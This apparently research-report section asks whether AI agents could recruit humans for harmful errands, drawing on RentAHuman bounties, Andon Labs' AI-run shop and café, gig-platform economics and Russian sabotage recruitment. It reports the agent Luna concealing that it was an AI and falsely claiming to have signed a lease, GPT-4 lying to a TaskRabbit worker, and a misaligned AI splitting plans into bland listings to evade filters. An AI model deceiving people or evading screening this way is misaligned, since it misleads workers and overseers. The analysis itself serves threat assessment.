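Most of these prices are below the site-wide median of $25, so the posters offered little risk premium. Three of the suspicious bounties still drew 72, 79 and 87 applications, well above the median of 29. This is weak support for the scrutiny version of the claim, in which people who need money ask fewer questions. Applying is free, the applicants may not have recognised the task as abuse, and there is no record of how many would have gone through with it. Similar jobs have long appeared on older freelance sites.

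The site seems to have had no content screening at the time, so Mehta and Deshkumar tested what a basic filter could have caught. They wrote seven rules based on keywords and numerical thresholds and ran them over the 303 bounties. The rules flagged 52, and the researchers themselves judged 51 of those to be abuse and one to be harmless.

The result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after reading and labelling the same bounties and did not try them on new ones. They also didn't count obvious spam and test posts as false positives. The test counted 51 cases of abuse, but the table adds up to 35. Either 16 abusive bounties never got a class or the test used a looser definition of abuse.

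Mehta and Deshkumar present the rules as a bare minimum and acknowledge that a careful poster could evade them. The filter worked on this sample because the abuse was crude and the posters hardly tried to hide it. Language models are good at writing bland, plausible job descriptions. If an AI system splits a plan into lawful errands, as in Krook's example of the backpack and the storage space, a filter may have nothing to flag in any single listing.

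### Why so few people got hired

Applicants outnumbered filled places by about 100 to one at a time when the United States had nothing like mass unemployment. Slack in the labour market could still have contributed, because applicants could come from almost anywhere. Profiles list more than 100 countries, and people could do over 90 per cent of the tasks remotely. Helm contacted hundreds of users and found some who badly needed work, none of whom had ever got a job through the site. The world already had enough underemployed people to give a small marketplace far more applicants than jobs, and a recession would mostly have added more applicants.

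Weak demand best explains the low number of jobs. After the first week, posters added only about 10 to 15 bounties a day, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claimed workers. Many of the known jobs are advertising, experiments or jokes. Rival sites also had few listings. YeckehZaare found one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans in May, and an August check found no open listings on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans. Either few agents had both money and a real errand, or their users preferred to hire people in the usual ways.

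But weak demand can't explain every failure. Landes describes a $40 offer to collect a parcel from a US post office that drew 30 applicants, yet after two days nobody had collected the parcel. The errand was real and the pay was decent, but the hirer had no way to tell which applicants would turn up, or perhaps the agent wasn't able to choose one and make the arrangements. In the cost formula, this lowers q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and more applicants do little to raise q if the hirer can't tell which are reliable.

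Workers could do a task and never be paid, and hirers could pay for a faked photograph. Hirers protected themselves by demanding proof. In May, 37 per cent of tasks required a photo, 27 per cent a video and 31 per cent something that identified the worker. YeckehZaare found that tasks with heavier demands drew slightly fewer applications per place, but the link disappeared after allowing for how long each listing had been up. Workers may have become used to giving personal details to strangers, which would help a hirer with bad intentions.

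By then, there may have been fewer applicants. Only 404 of the 779 tasks in the May sample showed any applications, even though the site claimed more profiles than in February. The two samples are not really comparable, since hirers had cancelled about half of the tasks in the later one, some perhaps before anyone could apply. Still, people may have stopped checking a site that rarely paid. If so, the supply of workers depends on a hirer's reputation as well as on how much people need money, and a hirer who cheats could run short of applicants even in a slump.

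Very little here supports the claim about pay. The sign-holder in Budapest made $35 an hour, while Rogers asked for $5 and got no offers. A hirer with 29 applicants at $25 could probably have found somebody at $15, but saving $10 matters little if nobody collects the parcel. An AI system with some money could do more for itself by paying promptly, answering questions and building a record as a good client, none of which requires a recession.

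## Andon Labs: AI managers that hire staff

Many people offered to work for AI agents on RentAHuman, but few got hired. On a smaller scale, the start-up Andon Labs gave AI agents real businesses to run, and the agents hired a few people for ordinary jobs. Two of these businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, opened in April 2026.

In 2023, it was news that an AI model could get a stranger's help, as GPT-4 did by lying to the TaskRabbit worker. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, operated the website for it, so GPT-4 mostly supplied the messages, including the lie. Three years later, an agent could advertise a job, interview people by voice, agree their pay and then manage them. The 2023 test is now mainly of historical interest, although the San Francisco agent also tended not to mention that it was an AI.

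### Hiring for a shop

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023. The company makes money by testing leading developers' models on real-world tasks, according to *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg report republished by Accounting Today. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing the start-up. Much of the public record comes from Andon's own posts and interviews. Andon benefits from a good story because it sells such tests, though it has freely shared embarrassing details.

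Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a debit card to an AI agent called Luna and told it to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), originally a New York Times article. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what the best agents could do.

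NBC News's *AI is the boss at this retail store* reports that Andon's initial instructions listed hiring an employee among the priorities, so the idea was not Luna's own. Luna did most of the rest. Andon's launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, says that in the first five minutes Luna made profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, wrote a job description, uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to verify the business, and got the listings live.

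Luna told NBC News by email that more than 100 people applied, though it also falsely claimed in an email to have signed the lease. Andon's staff put the number of interviews at around 20. Luna immediately turned down many applicants, including students looking for part-time work, because they had no retail experience. It offered some people a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

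NBC reported two hires when the shop opened on 10 April. The New York Times article, published about two weeks later, mentions three workers. One of them, Felix Johnson, had long worked in retail. Luna offered him $21 an hour and he negotiated $24, while the other two, both women, got $22. Luna said this was because Johnson had more experience. The jobs had no health benefits.

### Applicants who didn't know

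Luna kept its camera off in interviews and did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When an Andon employee asked why, it replied that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". When one candidate remarked that they couldn't see its face, Luna admitted that it was an AI and didn't have a face.

Luna may have been right about the effect, since fewer people took part in the jobseeker experiment when they expected AI to do the matching. Several of Luna's applicants were wary of an AI interviewer, but neither Andon nor the reporters say how many withdrew. It is also unclear how many applicants never learned that Luna was an AI.

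Johnson was suspicious for a different reason. He had found the advertisement on Indeed, where "there are usually a lot of AI scams," he told NBC. After the interview he was impressed and a little jarred, and he took the job. He told Bloomberg that he wanted new experiences, such as arranging consignment deals with vendors, and that the pay helped. He also worried about AI's energy use and effect on society, and thought tech booms had mostly been bad for San Francisco.

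The artist who painted the shop's mural reacted much more strongly. Luna had found the artist through Yelp, and the artist did not know at first that the client was an AI. The job "felt a bit like a scam" until the artist confronted Luna. The artist opposed AI on environmental grounds, did not want to do publicity for an AI company and asked NBC for anonymity, fearing that Luna might retaliate. The artist still finished the mural, saying "I am just a worker trying to do a job".

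This case is useful for the recruitment question because the artist found out only halfway through, and then objected but did not refuse. The artist may have continued for money, out of professional pride or to keep an agreement, and the task was harmless in any case. Someone delivering a parcel who discovered halfway through that it contained something illegal would have much better reasons to stop.

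### The café in Stockholm

Andon's second agent, Mona, used Google's Gemini and had a budget of a little over $21,000 to run a café. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Andon told it to aim for a profit, be friendly and work out the operational details itself. An Andon employee told Euronews (2026) that Mona "figured out that someone needed to make the coffee". Mona advertised for staff on Indeed and LinkedIn and held phone interviews. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona also screened the CVs and made the offers without human help.

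If Andon's account is right, Mona's hiring comes closer to the threat models than Luna's did. Mona had a goal, found that it required human physical work, and hired staff to do it. An agent with a harmful goal could reason in the same way. But here everyone involved could see what the café was for, and hiring people to make coffee is ordinary.

Mona was difficult to work for. It often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them, according to Andon's post as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Despite these problems, one barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, did not seem to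 fear for his job and thought that middle managers had more to worry about.

### Rotas, lateness and a dismissal

Luna was better at finding staff than at organising them. According to SFist (2026), it failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to get an employee to come in at the last minute. Later in April, its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. It also booked an internet installation for early on a Sunday morning before asking an Andon employee whether she could be there.

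The agent could watch staff through still images from a security camera. After seeing an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook. Petersson said this felt dystopian. Yet it could also go weeks without acting on a much bigger problem.

One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. The handbook Luna had written called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and dismissal if the lateness continued, but the handbook was no longer in Luna's working memory. According to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

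The worker had also asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because the shop would have been unstaffed if they left.

Eventually Andon's staff stepped in. They asked Luna to search its memory for its rules and then to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon says this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but acknowledges that it had to remind Luna to act.

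The reports differ on how passive Luna had been. The Next Web and Ynetnews describe months of escalating warnings and extra training, which is hard to reconcile with 11 late arrivals that Luna never recorded. Perhaps it dealt with some of them and ignored the rest. Petersson thought a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner.

Luna then rushed to find a replacement. Barmann reports that it recommended someone who might have been underqualified and had already missed an interview. Luna had just lost a worker over poor attendance, so this choice suggests that its difficulty was something other than attracting applicants.

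### What the agents did and what people supplied

| Part of the business | What Luna did | What people at Andon Labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the shop and ordered internet, rubbish collection and a security system | Signed the lease and helped with permits |
| Money | Chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and paid by card | Provided the $100,000, opened the bank account and approved large purchases |
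| Hiring | Wrote the advertisement, interviewed people, chose them and agreed their pay | Told Luna to hire someone and became the legal employer |
| Management | Set shifts, wrote the handbook and sent instructions over Slack | Paid the staff and settled questions such as pay for cancelled shifts |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted it, reviewed it and carried it out |

The lease alone committed Andon to $270,000 over three years, well over twice what it gave Luna to spend. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. That may well be accurate for stock orders and shifts, but people provided what the business needed to satisfy a landlord or a bank.

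Formal employment mattered to the workers too. Andon guaranteed their pay and gave them full legal protection, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Johnson could work for a boss he had never seen because he could sue the company behind it. A misaligned AI hiring in secret would have to replace that assurance, for example by paying in advance, or else set up or borrow a company. Indeed's request for company papers is a small obstacle to an AI without a company. In Sweden, many official services require BankID, an electronic proof of identity. Mona could apply to the police for outdoor seating partly because that service did not require it.

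The two businesses show that AI agents could do ordinary hiring reasonably well by spring 2026. They don't show misaligned recruitment, because the agents were doing what Andon had asked. The most worrying part is that Luna kept quiet about being an AI because it expected honesty to put people off. This was a small concealment in the service of an approved goal, but a misaligned agent would have the same reason to keep quiet and would have more to conceal.

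### What more unemployment would have changed

More applicants would have helped Luna very little. It already had over 30 applications per hire, even by the New York Times count of three hires, and software can read another hundred at almost no cost. The applicants might have been better, since a recession would have put more experienced shop workers on the market, but Luna would still have had to recognise them in a five-minute call.

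The effect on pay is easier to estimate. Johnson's bargaining raised his pay by $3 an hour, or about 14 per cent. If other jobs had been scarcer, he might have accepted the first offer, which would have saved his employer about $6,200 over a year of full-time work, less than one month's rent. Pay could not legally have fallen much further, because San Francisco's minimum wage was a little over $19 an hour. A hirer operating outside the law could ignore that limit, though its workers might want extra pay for the risk.

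By August, the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200. Lower wages would have slowed the losses slightly but wouldn't have fixed the shop's lack of customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a reporter's September account of a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy.

Unemployment might have had a larger effect on punctuality. Labour economists have long argued that people take more care to keep a job when another would be hard to find. The worker in San Francisco was on time for only six of 23 shifts. If the task is opening the shop on time, then q, the chance of success in the cost formula, was about 26 per cent. Doubling it would have been worth far more than $3 an hour. But fear of dismissal only motivates workers who expect the boss to notice, and Luna let most of the late arrivals pass. An agent with a better memory would benefit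 more from high unemployment than Luna could.

The workers' statements give some support to the idea that need makes people more tolerant of an AI employer. In April, Johnson said that Luna used a kind tone and checked in often. He also relied on a housing voucher to stay in the city, and he explained taking a job with an AI despite his views on tech by joking that life is full of double standards. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), quotes a worker who found the arrangement sickening but was there because he needed a job. The article names him as Felix Carson, but he may be Johnson under a garbled name.

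That is a direct statement from a worker, and it fits the claim that people put up with more when their other options are worse. But it is one person's remark about a legal job with guaranteed pay, and it doesn't show whether he would have carried a suspicious parcel for the same employer. Staff who disliked the arrangement also told reporters so, and a misaligned AI could not risk having many employees like that. Longer jobs give people more time to notice something wrong than a single errand does, and unemployment would not reduce that risk unless it also made them afraid to talk.

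Some people will help an AI agent for free. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, tried to gather 100 people to celebrate a story the agents had written. About two dozen people came to a park in San Francisco, unpaid, and a volunteer hosted. The attendees knew that AI agents had organised the event, and that was most of the attraction, so a recession would probably have made little difference to the turnout. Agents can't always rely on such curiosity, though. The programmer Rob Pike, who had not agreed to take part in the experiment, was furious when AI Village agents later sent him unsolicited emails of thanks, as Willison recalls.

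## Online labour platforms: how many people are waiting for work

RentAHuman and the Andon Labs businesses had far more applicants than jobs, but they were small and unusual. Older online labour platforms have matched people with short jobs for about two decades, and economists have studied them much more closely. Some, such as Upwork and Freelancer, handle projects that last days or months, while others, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, handle tasks that take a few minutes and pay a few cents.

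Nearly all of this work happens at a computer, so the research is a better guide to hiring a translator than to hiring someone to collect a parcel. It shows how much spare labour these markets had before AI agents hired anyone, and how workers respond to pay and to unemployment where they live.

### Profiles, workers and people looking for work

*How many online workers are there in the world?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) gives the most transparent count. It covers 351 platforms where people deliver work over the internet, which excludes ride-hailing and food delivery. The researchers estimated that these platforms had 163 million worker profiles at the end of 2020, of which only about 14 million had ever earned anything.

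The World Bank report *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023) covered 545 platforms, including many local ones that earlier counts had missed. It also used an online survey in 17 countries, which gave much higher numbers.

| Who the estimate covers | Estimate | Why it isn't the number of people waiting for work |
|---|---|---|
| Registered profiles (Kässi and colleagues) | 163 million | Many people have several profiles, and many have lost interest |
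| Profiles that have ever had paid work (Kässi and colleagues) | 14 million | Some of these people now have all the work they want |
| Profiles with ten projects or $1,000 in earnings (Kässi and colleagues) | 3.3 million | These are the most successful workers |
| Registered people, counted once each (Datta and Chen) | 154 million | Some signed up out of curiosity |
| People active on the sites each month (Datta and Chen) | 52 million | It mixes people who have work with people looking for it |
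| Anyone who does online gig work, even occasionally (Datta and Chen) | Up to 435 million | Many have another job |

The 163 million figure is fairly reliable, because public figures for individual platforms account for 140 million of it. The 14 million figure is much less reliable, because only seven platforms revealed what share of their workers had ever had a job, and those shares ranged from 0.2 per cent to 36.8 per cent. Kässi and colleagues used the average, 8.6 per cent. Using the median, 1.3 per cent, would reduce the 14 million to about 2 million. They also corrected for people who have several profiles and people who share one, and estimated that 9.3 million people had ever worked and 2.2 million had worked a significant amount.

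Platforms don't publish how many of their workers are active, so Datta and Chen estimated the World Bank's figure of 52 million from visits to the websites, after removing clients and people who left straight away. Someone who spends a whole month applying for jobs and gets none counts as active. Many of the people waiting for work are therefore included in the 52 million, so subtracting it from 154 million doesn't give the number waiting.

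Newer global estimates are hard to find. When the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on platform work in June 2026, *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) still quoted the World Bank's range of 154 to 435 million. Dragstra applied it to platform workers in general, although it covers only online work, not driving or delivery.

Kässi and colleagues interpret the gap between the number of people registered and the number working as a sign of "vast oversupply". They are probably right, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. Signing up is free and takes a few minutes, so the many unused profiles mainly show that joining is easy. Two thirds of the gig workers in the World Bank's survey did online work only occasionally or as a second occupation. A teacher who opened an account in 2019 and forgot about it is counted in the gap but would not answer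 an advertisement.

Applications are better evidence, because applying takes some effort. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) uses the complete records of a large freelance platform from January 2008 to June 2010. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 hourly jobs, and buyers hired 1,100 of them, or one applicant in fifteen. Each job drew about 26 applications, close to the median of 29 on RentAHuman. Most jobs went unfilled despite the large surplus of workers.

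Those records come from a deep recession, and the count of 163 million profiles from the first year of the pandemic, so both may reflect a larger surplus of workers than in a normal year. But applicants came from all over the world, as on RentAHuman, so an American recovery would probably have removed only part of the surplus.

### How little pay matters on Mechanical Turk

On Mechanical Turk, the buyer (called a requester) sets a price and workers accept or decline it. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measures how much the number of workers who accept changes when the price changes. Monopsony is a buyer's power to cut pay without losing many workers. It is usually measured by the labour supply elasticity, the percentage change in labour offered when pay changes by one per cent. If a requester cuts pay by 10 per cent and loses half the workers, the elasticity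 is about 5 and the requester has little power. If hardly anyone leaves, the elasticity is close to zero and the requester has a lot of power.

The first part of the study used records of more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 to test whether better-paid tasks disappear from the site sooner. In a simple comparison, higher pay appears to slow a task down, because requesters pay more for long or dull tasks, which workers avoid. Dube and colleagues therefore trained one model to predict each task's pay from its description and other features, and another to predict how long it would stay on the site. They then checked whether tasks that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. Ten per cent more pay went with a task filling only about 0.8 per cent sooner.

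Descriptions can't capture everything that makes a task unpleasant, so the second part reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. Three began with a cheap survey that asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future tasks. The researchers split those who said yes into groups and showed each group the same new task at a different rate of pay. Each worker could see only one rate, and the task looked like any other on the site. The other two experiments offered people who had just finished a task more of the same work for a randomly chosen bonus.

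In one of the experiments, the job was to mark an Amazon review as positive or negative, and each price went to 600 people:

| Pay | People who accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 357 | $10.71 |
| 4 cents | 351 | $14.04 |
| 5 cents | 371 | $18.55 |

Raising pay from 3 to 5 cents, an increase of two thirds, brought in 14 more people, or about 4 per cent. Because the requester also had to pay the extra 2 cents to everyone who would have worked for 3, the total bill rose by $7.84, or 56 cents for each additional worker. The raise was not worth it for the requester. The differences in acceptance are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the other experiments and the records of posted tasks also suggest that higher pay attracts few extra workers. The estimates cluster around an elasticity of 0.1.

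By a standard formula, an employer who offers everyone the same pay and faces an elasticity of e earns the most by paying e/(1 + e) of what the work is worth. That is 83 per cent at an elasticity of 5 and 9 per cent at 0.1. Dube and colleagues use a fuller version, which also counts how pay affects people's willingness to keep working, and conclude that workers get less than 20 per cent of the value they produce. This assumes that requesters use all their power over pay.

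None of this requires a recession, since US unemployment fell for most of the period in which the tasks appeared. Dube and colleagues think the requesters' power comes from differences in workers' tastes and from the difficulty of comparing tasks. Workers can't sort the list by real hourly pay, because a task may take longer than advertised or the requester may reject the work. These problems remain in a boom, so the pay version of the recruitment claim adds little on a site like this, where a hirer can already pay very little.

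The same low elasticity makes the numbers version stronger, at least for a hirer who needs many people at once. With an elasticity of 0.1, a hirer would have to multiply pay by about 2.6 to get 10 per cent more workers through pay alone. If higher unemployment brought in that many more workers, the hirer would get them without raising pay, though this would help much less if the hirer needed only one courier.

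The elasticity of 0.1 may not hold for errands, let alone dangerous ones. People who may hardly notice the difference between 3 and 5 cents would notice the difference between $30 and $50. The tasks were also harmless and done at home. Even so, about 40 per cent of the people offered the review task turned it down at every price, so low elasticity doesn't mean that workers accept anything.

### Freelancers keep more of the gains

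On the freelance platform that Stanton and Thomas studied, workers name their own hourly rate for each job. Even with fifteen applicants for every one hired, hired workers earned about $1.97 an hour more than the least they would have accepted. Buyers gained $2.27 an hour compared with not hiring, so workers kept about 46 per cent of the total gain.

This is consistent with the Mechanical Turk result of less than 20 per cent, which is a share of the whole value of the work, not of the gain. It also shows that having many applicants doesn't push pay down as far as it could. Buyers see freelancers as quite different from one another, and the average buyer considers only 18 applicants before deciding, mostly the earliest, so the rest hardly compete. The same worker bid only 3.6 per cent less as the sixtieth applicant than as one of the first ten.

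So if a recession made a job's queue several times longer, the extra competition might lower bids by a few per cent. Unemployment could also lower bids more directly, by worsening workers' alternatives. Stanton and Thomas have some evidence that alternatives matter. They used changes in exchange rates, which alter how well a job paid in dollars compares with local work, to explain differences in bids between countries. Workers they surveyed in 2023 confirmed that they take exchange rates into account.

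The study also roughly estimates the cost of search, s in the cost formula. Considering one applicant cost a buyer about $1.21 in time and effort, so considering 18 cost about $22, nearly as much as the median payment on RentAHuman. For small jobs, an agent that reads the applications itself could therefore save more on search than from any plausible fall in wages.

The records are old, and platforms have since become better at matching people, which may have increased competition. Workers in the 2023 survey reported margins of 23 to 38 per cent above their costs, close to the estimates from the older data, but the survey covered only 113 workers.

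### When unemployment rises at home

If unemployment makes people easier to recruit online, more of them should appear on online labour platforms when local jobs disappear. Huang, Burtch and colleagues (2020), in *Unemployment and Worker Participation in the Gig Economy*, tested this by combining data from a leading platform with official US county unemployment figures. A 1 per cent increase in county unemployment was associated with a 21.8 per cent increase in the number of residents working on the platform, and residents also bid for more projects.

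The "1 per cent" presumably means one percentage point, such as a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, since the effect would otherwise be implausibly large. Even so, an increase of 21.8 per cent is large, but it starts from a small base. In a hypothetical county with a labour force of 100,000 and 100 people working on the platform, a rise of one percentage point would leave 1,000 more people unemployed and add about 22 workers to the platform, so most of the newly unemployed would do something else.

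The increase was larger in counties with good internet access and younger, better educated residents, and where people's social ties were spread over a wider area. These people can sell skilled work online and may have little interest in queuing at a post office for $25.

*Unemployment and Online Labor* (Borchert, Hirth and colleagues, 2018) also uses US data, from a platform for very small tasks. It compares commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, and finds that more people joined and started doing tasks when local unemployment rose. Workers also became willing to accept lower pay during normal working hours, when they would otherwise have been at a job. This is probably the most direct evidence for the pay version of the claim, because it concerns the reservation wage (the lowest pay a worker will accept) and not just the number of people.

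Two of their other results weaken it. Workers became more responsive to pay when unemployment was high, so a hirer who offered less than others would lose more workers than in good times. The effect was also temporary, because people used the platform to get through a bad period and existing users did not keep working more afterwards. Mass unemployment that lasted for years might be different, but local ups and downs in the labour market can't show whether it would be.

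### What AI has done to freelancers

AI may be adding to the spare labour on these platforms by doing the work itself. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to generative AI had 2 per cent fewer contracts and earned 5 per cent less after the tools came out in 2022. The study compared them with freelancers in less exposed occupations on the same platform, before and after the release.

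A press release about the same research, INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), makes the effect sound much worse, with AI "slashing" opportunities and pay. It reports that successful freelancers lost the most. For every 1 per cent more that a freelancer had earned in the past, monthly income fell by a further 1.7 per cent. At that rate, someone who had earned 10 per cent more than a colleague would lose about another 15 per cent of their income, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5 per cent. The finding that successful freelancers lost more is easier to believe than the size of the effect, though it is a little surprising, since one might expect AI to replace the weakest workers first.

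Averages over broad occupations can hide larger changes. In *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market*, the University of Copenhagen describes a study that sorted freelance jobs by skill into those ChatGPT could replace, those it could assist and those it did not affect. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell 20 to 50 per cent below the expected trend. Demand for some skills that complement AI, such as building chatbots, grew quickly.

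Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports, using Upwork's own figures, that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work on the platform, while earnings from AI-related jobs rose 25 per cent in a year. Freelancers in those jobs earned over 40 per cent more an hour than others. Upwork (2026) found in a survey of 2,400 skilled American office workers that the share who freelance had risen from 28 to 38 per cent in one year. Upwork makes its money from freelancing, so it has an interest in making it look popular. People may also have started freelancing for different reasons, such as losing a secure job, wanting more freedom or needing evening work to keep up with prices, and only some of these would make them easier to recruit.

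Most careful estimates cover the first generation of these tools, which could draft text but not carry out a project alone. The agents of late 2026 can do far more of a freelancer's job, so the losses have probably grown.

AI could also lower freelance pay even if the number of jobs doesn't fall. Freelancers keep part of the gains because buyers see them as different from each other. Stanton and Thomas estimated that a typical difference in workers' characteristics affected demand as much as a 38 per cent difference in pay. If AI tools bring a weak translator close to the level of a strong one, buyers have less reason to pay more for the strong one.

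But an AI agent has little use for a cheaper translator, because it can translate text itself, and a writer in Manila who loses clients can't collect a parcel in Cleveland. The recruitment claim depends on whether displaced freelancers move into local gig work, and the platform studies don't track that.

### Driving as a fallback

For many people who lose a job, the most accessible local gig work is driving. It takes a car, a licence and a background check, and the first payment can arrive within days. What they could earn by driving sets the minimum they will accept for an errand.

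Robotaxis could lower that floor without replacing every driver. If they took the busiest routes in a city, the remaining drivers would wait longer between fares and earn less an hour. Many would move to food and parcel delivery, which would lower earnings there too. The effect would be local, because robotaxi companies start in a few cities and a person laid off elsewhere could still drive.

The people this affects would also suit an AI agent much better than freelance writers would. They live in the right city, have a car and a phone, know the area and are used to taking instructions from an app without meeting anyone. A driver who picks up sealed bags all day for people they never see may not find another such request strange. If anything in the gig economy supports the recruitment claim for physical tasks, it is probably this group.

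This is still a prediction. Driverless cars also compete with the drivers they displace for delivery work, since they can carry a parcel across town if someone loads it at one end and someone unloads it at the other. If robotaxis spread slowly, many drivers could leave for other work before earnings fell far.

### Abusive work before AI agents

People were hiring freelancers for abusive work long before software could do the hiring. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) studied more than seven years of postings on Freelancer.com and posted jobs of their own. They found a regular trade in work that helped people abuse websites. The largest categories were creating accounts in bulk, faking connections on social networks, and raising spam pages in search results.

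Fifteen years later, the suspicious listings on RentAHuman again included fake accounts and social media manipulation. In both places the jobs were small and dull, and often looked much like ordinary marketing or data entry. A worker paid to open fifty email accounts might suspect something, or might think the accounts were for testing software.

*Dirty Jobs* shows that before AI agents, buyers of this kind of work could find sellers on an ordinary freelance site in both good and bad economic times. It doesn't show that the sellers were poorer or more desperate than other freelancers, since the postings record what buyers wanted and paid, not the workers' finances.

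Nobody seems to have tested the scrutiny version of the claim, which is that insecure workers accept doubtful tasks more often than secure ones. The unemployment studies counted people and bids but did not record what the jobs were for, and the Mechanical Turk experiments varied pay for tasks that nobody would object to.

There are reasons to expect an effect. Many gig workers have little to fall back on. In Indonesia, Datta and Chen found that only 34 per cent had emergency savings and around 60 per cent were struggling to meet their financial obligations. Most people on the platforms also have no ratings to protect. A freelancer with two hundred good reviews would lose a lot if the site closed the account for fraud, whereas someone who has never had a job there can open another one.

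One reason for doubt is that people who spend hours a day on these sites see many scams and may be better than most at recognising them. Another is that poor workers have more to lose from doing a job and not getting paid, and a strange request is often a sign that they won't be.

The design that Dube and colleagues drew on could answer the question fairly cheaply. Researchers would survey workers about their savings and other income, then offer randomly assigned groups the same small task at different rates of pay, with either an innocent or a slightly suspicious description. The task would have to be harmless, and the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards. If workers without savings were no more likely than others to accept the suspicious version, the scrutiny version of the claim would be doubtful. If they were much more likely to accept it, low pay would be the smaller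 part of the problem.

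## Russian sabotage in Europe: strangers recruited online for small payments

Since 2022, Russia's intelligence services have used messaging apps to offer many people in Europe money for illegal tasks such as painting slogans, photographing infrastructure and setting fire to buildings. The recruiter is often in another country, never meets the worker, pays by the task and hides its purpose. A misaligned AI would have to work in much the same way, so this is the closest human parallel to the recruitment claim, which no researcher has yet tested by offering gig workers a suspicious task to see who accepts. The Russian tasks are also far more dangerous than those on RentAHuman, where even the suspicious ones paid too little to include much of a risk premium.

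*Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes a typical case. In March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London and filmed the blaze. One of the burned units held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The video went to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old who was in contact over Telegram with Wagner, a Russian paramilitary organisation. British investigators concluded that the three arsonists did not know they were working for Russia.

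The recruits were only partly unwitting, because they knew they were committing arson but not that they were helping a foreign state. They could ask for extra money to cover the risk of an arson conviction, but not the further risk of having helped that state. An AI system could hide its identity from recruits in the same way, but they would still know that burning down a warehouse is a crime.

### After the expulsions

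European governments have expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Odessa Journal gives a total of over 600 since 2018, citing a report by the think tank GLOBSEC and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute. With fewer officers in Europe, Russia came to depend more on low-level agents, people with no intelligence training whom a state service hires for limited tasks.

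Cases of arson or serious sabotage then rose from two in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

This growth began because Russia had lost trained staff and still wanted the work done, so it looked for strangers, as an AI system without staff would have to. But the supply of possible recruits also grew at about the same time, because the war drove millions of Ukrainians into other European countries, where many lacked secure work.

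Russia's recruiters seem to look for people who are short of money. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026), Western intelligence officials told the Financial Times that former Wagner recruiters now search Europe for financially vulnerable people willing to commit sabotage. The same recruiters used to sign up soldiers in poor regions of Russia. If the officials are right, experienced recruiters think financial need makes people easier to recruit. This is good support for the recruitment claim, but it concerns financial need in general rather than unemployment, and people with jobs can also be deep in debt.

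Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works*, thinks people exaggerate how new this practice is. Soviet services also directed agents from a distance when surveillance was heavy, which then meant telling them to buy a particular model of radio. Some agents who began with simple observations went on to more valuable work. Riehle expects Russia to hope for the same from its recruits today, so he dislikes the popular term "disposable agents".

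### What the jobs pay

The most detailed figures on pay come from *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a 2026 paper by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws mainly on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw with police, academics, journalists and policy experts, and on interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency. RUSI does not name the participants, and most of the figures are what one informed person reported, not averages over a known set of cases.

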